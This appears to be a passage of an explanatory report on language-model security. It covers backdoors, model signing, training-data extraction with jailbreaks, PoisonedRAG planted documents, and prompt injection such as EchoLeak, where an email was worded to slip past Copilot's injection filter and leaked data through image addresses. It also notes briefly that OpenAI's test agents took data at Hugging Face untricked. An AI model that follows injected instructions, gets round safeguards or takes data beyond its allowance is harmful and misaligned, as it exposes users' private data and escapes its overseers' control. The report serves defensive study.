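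Detectors also transfer poorly. In TrojAI, methods that worked on images often failed on text and took a lot of work to adapt. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found similar problems among language models alone. They ran published attacks and defences under the same conditions, then paired attacks from one phase of fine-tuning with defences designed for another. The defences rarely worked outside their own phase, and the results depended on the model's design and on whether it had already received safety training.

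The attacks were unreliable too. Some methods of editing weights directly had less effect on recent models than on older ones. A backdoor meant to carry over from one language to another failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion weights, although earlier work had reported near-perfect transfer in larger models. Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless examples alone could weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests, so a drop in safety doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model. A detector's published success rate is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform on a different model facing an unknown attack.

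### Removing a backdoor without retraining

The earlier experiments showed that someone who knows what a backdoor does can usually weaken it with corrective fine-tuning. This may not be enough, because a hospital, for example, could hardly accept a model that still produced the output an attacker wanted some of the time.

The TrojAI programme studied three kinds of remedy: rejecting inputs that seem to contain a trigger, altering inputs so that the trigger stops working, and correcting the model. Rejecting or altering inputs leaves the backdoor in the weights, so if the hospital passed a copy of its model to the partner clinic, the clinic would need the same filter.

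Correcting the model is the only one of these remedies that carries over when the weights are copied, but Reese and colleagues describe complete removal without damage to normal performance as an unsolved scientific problem. Mitigation can reduce the threat, but the defender can't be certain that nothing remains. Testing the repaired model with the old trigger shows only whether that trigger still works, and the attacker may have planted others. An owner who has a version of the model from before the attack would do better to go back to it.

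### Where did the model come from?

Nobody can confirm that a model's weights are safe by inspecting them, so a buyer has to rely on the maker and needs to know who the maker is. The name on a repository is poor evidence of this. In May 2026 a repository called "Open-OSS/privacy-filter" imitated a real OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), it contained a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. It was among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face and showed more than 200,000 downloads before the site removed it. Its popularity did not mean it was safe, and may have attracted more people.

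Publishing a model's hash lets users detect a changed file, but only if the hash is kept up to date and users check the file against it. *BadNets* (2017), an early paper on backdoors in shared models, reported a published model that matched neither of the two hashes its author had posted at different times. The model's author had probably updated the model and forgotten to update the hash.

The same paper urged model repositories to require *digital signatures*. To sign a model, the publisher computes its hash and uses a secret key to produce a signature from it. Anyone can then use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. *Sentry* (2025) describes Sigstore, a software-signing system that developers now also use for models, and NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue. Anyone who checked for a valid OpenAI signature would have detected the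 fake OpenAI repository. Signatures would also help users detect files uploaded with a stolen hub password, provided the signing key was stored elsewhere.

A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers often sign the weights but not the templates and settings, which people expect to edit. A release could therefore contain the malicious templates described above alongside properly signed weights. Signing the whole release and checking it each time the model runs would close this gap, but few publishers on open hubs do so.

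### Signed originals and unsigned copies

Many people run a compressed copy of a model instead of the file its maker signed. Compression fits the model on an ordinary computer by storing each weight less precisely, often in about 4 bits instead of 16. Someone unconnected to the original maker usually does this. If that person signs the copy, the signature shows who made it, but not that it is faithful to the original.

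Checking a compressed model means repeating the compression and seeing whether the result is identical. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained usable files. None included enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression exactly. For 148 of them, the source material was available, but there was no description of the software and hardware that had done the compression, which the GGUF format has no field for. By comparison, Debian's volunteer maintainers can rebuild more than 96% of the operating system's packages identically.

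The gap looks fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight compressed files from four repositories. They couldn't reproduce any of the standard 4-bit files from the published information alone, but seven of the eight matched exactly once they worked out two undisclosed settings. They also found one software setting that gave identical results on every machine they tested and made the model only 0.06% worse at predicting text.

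An approximate match would not be enough, because different computers round numbers slightly differently and an attacker could hide changes among these harmless differences. The attacker could change as many as 0.2% of the weights this way, or more if the checker had to allow for a wider range of machines. A carefully targeted change escaped the statistical test. Even an exact match proves only that nobody tampered with the compression. It doesn't rule out a backdoor in the original weights, which the compressed copy would also contain.

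### Ingredients and ancestors

A *bill of materials* lists a product's components. For a model, it can name the datasets, parent model and software used, so that an owner who hears of a poisoned dataset can look up which models it affects. But the publisher writes the list, and a signature on it proves only who wrote it. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that there is no efficient way to tie a model cryptographically to its training data, so a developer can sign a list that omits a dataset, and the buyer has no practical way to catch the omission.

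A claim about a model's parent is easier to test. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights resemble its parent's far more closely than a separately trained model's would. Anyone with both sets of weights can compare them for evidence that the models are related, but the comparison can't show what the later training added. Without both sets, the buyer has to rely on the parent named on the model's page.

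Nguyen and colleagues used these declared parents to find the descendants of the 16,977 flagged models. Only 136 had any, but together they had 419 fine-tuned "children" with 22,963 downloads in total. The scanning database had also flagged 43 of the children. One model that classifies text as positive or negative had 24 children, of which four had moved to safetensors and the rest kept the older format that can run code. The totals are probably too low, because they leave out every model whose maker didn't name a parent.

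Converting a derived model to safetensors removes hostile code from its weight file, but doesn't remove a backdoor inherited from the original model's weights. Fine-tuning may or may not weaken that backdoor. A hospital that downloads an adapted medical model therefore needs to trace which models it was built from as well as scan its files.

Few developers seem to check either. Of the flagged models, 22.1% appeared in public code on GitHub, across 5,040 projects. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in how developers used these models in 1,156 program files, and found none in which the code verified a model's source before loading it. Some developers had switched on the option that lets a model run its own code.

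## How do private data leak out of a model and the systems connected to it?

Private data can leak from any part of a language model system that takes them in. In the report on the November 2025 Dagstuhl seminar, edited by Günnemann and colleagues, the privacy group named four stages at which this happens: pretraining, fine-tuning, prompting, and the work of agents that can open a user's files. Data from pretraining and fine-tuning are stored in the weights and leak when the model reproduces them. Data in prompts and files can leak even if the weights contain nothing private, because the model receives them as input while the system is running. A defence therefore has to match where the data are held. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that protection against memorisation does not stop a search tool from returning files the user has no right to see.

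### What counts as memorisation

Memorised text is stored in the weights, and *extraction* means getting the model to write it out. The usual test takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50 and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. If p is the opening and x the true continuation, the test succeeds when

Gen(p) = x

where Gen(p) is the text the model generates from p. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, call this *discoverable* memorisation, because only someone who already has the training text can run the test. They call a passage *extractable* if an attacker without the training data can construct a prompt that produces it.

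Longer matches are stronger evidence of extraction because a good model can guess a short phrase it has never seen. Nasr and colleagues checked news articles written after the training data was collected and found no overlap with it longer than 25 tokens, excluding direct quotations. They doubled that figure to be safe, and 50 tokens, or about 37 words, is now the usual minimum for a claim of extraction.

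Training GPT-3.5-turbo to act as ChatGPT's assistant hid the text it had memorised without removing it. The model rarely produced raw training text, so at first it seemed to have memorised almost nothing. Nasr and colleagues then found an attack that made it stop responding like an assistant, which raised the rate of training text in its output 150-fold. By comparing the output with nine terabytes of public web data, they identified more than 10,000 training examples for $200 in query fees. The attack worked on no other commercial model they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

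In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a language model's apparent memorisation could be good guessing. They gave OLMo 2 32B, an open model, the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries too recent to be in it. When the continuation was 10 tokens long, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be guesswork. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

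Cooper and colleagues also found that a model can memorise text that nobody could realistically extract by asking for it. If the model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has probability p of reproducing a passage on each attempt, an attacker needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of extracting it. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, 68.5% of the text of *The Da Vinci Code* scored higher than anything in a later book by the same author, which is evidence of memorisation. Only 12.3% would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The rest isn't necessarily safe, because anyone who holds the weights can calculate the probability the model assigns to a sentence without generating it, and might use this to test a guess about a person.

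### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, attacked four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book. If it continued roughly correctly, they repeatedly asked it to go on, without supplying more of the text. Two of the models refused at first and needed a *jailbreak*, a prompt altered to get round a model's safety training. The score counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. These were the best runs for the first Harry Potter novel:

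| Model | Share of book recovered | Jailbreak needed | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The settings differed from model to model, so the table can't be used to rank the companies' safeguards. GPT-4.1 scored low because it refused to continue after the first chapter, and starting from other chapters could extract different memorised text. Ahmed and colleagues tried 13 books, mostly ones that Llama was known to have memorised, and most attempts recovered 10% or less. Extraction failed at the first step, as expected, for a novel published in July 2025, after all four models were trained. All four are 2025 models, and the experiment doesn't show how much their successors would release.

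*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work finding that extraction increases with the size of the model and the number of times a text appears in the training data. A bestseller that appears many times is therefore easier to extract than a private detail that may appear only once. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites prior estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, a range too wide to be very informative about any one record. Rarity does not guarantee protection, since early attacks recovered some rare and sensitive text.

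The Dagstuhl group thought it debatable whether a model violates someone's privacy by repeating what that person chose to publish. It was more concerned about information that somebody else had posted, or that the person deleted after a developer had copied it. Deleting a web page does not change the weights of a model already trained on it.

### Why small fine-tuning sets raise the risk

Fine-tuning data are often private, such as medical notes, bank transactions or chats with customers. The sets are also small, which the Dagstuhl group expected to increase leakage about individuals. One note among 1,000 makes up 0.1% of the training examples, a far larger share than any single page has of a web-scale corpus. Developers also often train on each example in a small set several times. An attacker who knows that a hospital trained the model also knows what kind of text to ask for.

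Fine-tuning can also expose data that a model memorised earlier. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes an experiment in which Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and weakened the training that kept it from reciting memorised text. The altered model then reproduced pieces of *New York Times* articles. An organisation that fine-tunes someone else's model could likewise expose personal data that the original developer's safeguards had kept hidden.

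Researchers dispute how much text this method can recover. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the paper that Cooper criticises, reports that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books. Its measure counts matches as short as five words, pooled over 100 attempts at each excerpt, and its prompts contain detailed summaries that may reveal some of the wording. The paper also does not compare the results with those for books the models had never seen. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of hundreds of consecutive words, are real extraction and finds it plausible that fine-tuning could reveal much more, but objects to the headline percentage.

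### A guarantee, and what it costs

*Differential privacy* limits by mathematical proof how much a model can depend on any one training example. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by a single example, and let A be the training procedure, which includes some randomness. The procedure is (ε, δ)-private if, for every set of possible outcomes Y,

Pr[A(D) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ Y] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. Suppose a model trained without a certain note has a 1% chance of revealing a patient's diagnosis. With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, adding the note can raise that chance to at most e² × 1%, or about 7.4%. The bound holds regardless of what else the attacker knows or which prompts they try. To achieve it, the developer caps each example's influence on every weight update and then adds random noise.

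Google used differentially private training for the whole pretraining of VaultGemma, an open model with a billion weights. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some.

The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not a person. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counted separately. Under the standard rule for groups, the exponent grows with the number of sequences, so the bound for a text that appears seven times rises from e² to e¹⁴, or more than a million, which guarantees almost nothing. A hospital would want to protect all of a patient's notes together, and some secrets involve several people. The Dagstuhl group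 considered the choice of unit one reason language models are hard to audit.

Training VaultGemma to protect privacy made it much less capable. It scored 11.24 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 39.75. Sinha and colleagues say VaultGemma's overall usefulness is comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

Private training can also make a model state more falsehoods. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of statements that the real Wikipedia article supported. On AI topics, the privately trained VaultGemma scored 43.2% and Gemma 3 scored 51.9%; on science topics, the scores were 39.5% and 50.4%. The effect was smaller for fine-tuning. GPT-J, an older model, scored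 37.7% on the AI topics after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% after private fine-tuning with ε = 16, and 31.6% with ε = 8. The last figure is slightly below the 32.9% it scored before fine-tuning, although that difference could be chance.

This is likely because noise spreads the model's predictions over more possible words, including wrong ones. In a small experiment with invented facts, Ramesh and colleagues found that GPT-2 could learn a fact from 15 appearances in ordinary training. With ε at 13 or lower, it failed to learn the fact at any frequency they tried, up to 900 appearances. Those thresholds won't carry over directly to a model trained on far more text, since VaultGemma did learn some facts at ε = 2. But the conflict between privacy and learning rare facts is built into the method, because a rule that stops a model from learning what only one patient's note contains will also stop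 it from learning about a drug reaction that only one note describes.

### Text placed in the prompt

An organisation can give the model the relevant private records with each question instead of training on them. This keeps the records out of the weights, but anyone who can influence the conversation can try to extract them. The Dagstuhl group judged it particularly hard to prevent text supplied this way from leaking into later exchanges. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to assume that users can recover any hidden instructions, and so to keep passwords and personal data out of them.

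Retrieval systems can also leak private data in a less visible way. Many of them turn each question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for documents with similar numbers. An eavesdropper who intercepts the list can reconstruct sensitive parts of the original text, as Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*. A hospital that sends embeddings to an outside library should therefore treat them as patient data, even though they look meaningless to a person.

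### Planted documents

Retrieval also lets outsiders influence the answers. A planted document has to resemble the expected question closely enough for the system to fetch it, and then lead the model to the attacker's answer. PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2024, combines two pieces of text in each document, one for each purpose. Five such documents per question, in a collection of millions, produced the attacker's chosen answer more than 90% of the time.

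That is far fewer than the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments, because the search step gives the planted text directly to the model. But the attacker has to anticipate the question.

### How a hidden instruction steals data

A planted document can contain instructions as well as false claims. Planting instructions this way is called prompt injection, and attackers can use it to steal information from a system that has access to private data, reads text that outsiders can write, and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The attacker writes instructions for the model to fetch the private data and send them out.

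Singh and colleagues relate prompt injection to an old computer security problem called the *confused deputy*, in which someone without the authority to do something tricks a program that has it into doing it for them. Database programmers largely solved their version of the problem by sending commands and data separately. A language model receives both as one stream of tokens and cannot reliably distinguish the instructions from the data.

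EchoLeak, a flaw that the security company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, let an attacker extract confidential data without the victim clicking on anything. Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and company files. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions, worded as if for a human reader so that Microsoft's injection filter would let them through. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot would retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and put confidential details into the address of an image. The employee's browser would automatically try to load the image, which sent the details out. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites, but the researchers found a route through one of Microsoft's own approved services. Microsoft fixed the flaw and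 said that it knew of no affected customers.

An agent can also take data without anybody having tricked it, as OpenAI's test agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### A plug-in that copied every email

A malicious plug-in can leak data without deceiving the model. In September 2025 the security company Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, an unofficial plug-in that let AI assistants send email through the email service Postmark. Fifteen versions worked as advertised, but the next one added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the plug-in's author. The assistant and the user both behaved correctly throughout, and the user would have seen each message go to the right person.

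The plug-in used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, count more than 10,000 public MCP servers, the programs that offer such tools. They argue that defences designed for a model that only reads and writes text don't fully work for one that uses tools to act. Some remedies, such as new safeguards for MCP itself, also depend on institutional coordination that doesn't yet exist.

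### Defences and their limits

*Access rights* are the most familiar defence. The system should search only the files the person asking may open, and each plug-in should get only the permissions its task requires. These limits stop one employee from reading another's files through the assistant. They would not have stopped EchoLeak, which targeted documents the victim was entitled to read, or postmark-mcp, because an email tool needs access to emails.

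*Separating untrusted content* means labelling outside text so that the model treats it as information and ignores any instructions in it. The model may disregard the label, which is only more text. A stricter design gives the outside text to a model that has no tools or private data, and passes on only a narrow result, such as a date or a dosage. The program around the model enforces that limit, so it holds even when an injection succeeds. This design makes the assistant somewhat less useful, and it does not block a false dosage.

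*Restricting outgoing channels* may be the best way to stop theft, because stolen data have to leave through some channel. The system can block images and links that load automatically, allow connections only to approved addresses, and ask a person to confirm each email. EchoLeak got past a list of approved addresses because one of them could forward requests elsewhere. People who confirm dozens of harmless requests a day may also stop reading them.

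Filters that look for injected instructions help too, but attackers can reword their text until it passes. At the November 2025 seminar, Ilia Shumailov said that effective, deployable defences against prompt injection remained limited, and Giovanni Cherubin of Microsoft Research argued that every approach so far has inherent limits. It is safer to design the system so that no session has all three parts of the trifecta. A hospital could let its assistant read external guidelines in one session and patients' records in another, with no automatic path between them.

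### Conversations and saved memories

Users hand over private data too, and the Dagstuhl group noted that people tell chatbots intimate things they would not tell friends or doctors. What happens to that data depends on the provider and on the user's settings, such as ChatGPT's opt-out from training. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep consumers' conversations for up to five years if they allowed training, and for 30 days otherwise. A provider may still store conversations after a user opts out of training, so a break-in could expose recent ones. Deleting a conversation can keep it out of future training runs, but can't remove it from a model already trained on it.

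Some chatbots save notes about the user and add them to later prompts. This saved memory is separate from both the stored conversation and the model's weights. The notes can include things the user never said but the system inferred, such as a political leaning or a weakness. Like an injected instruction, private data in these notes can outlast the conversation they came from, so deleting the conversation may leave the notes in place. The 2025 group warned that this makes it harder to promise how long data will persist or to say whether a deletion has taken effect.
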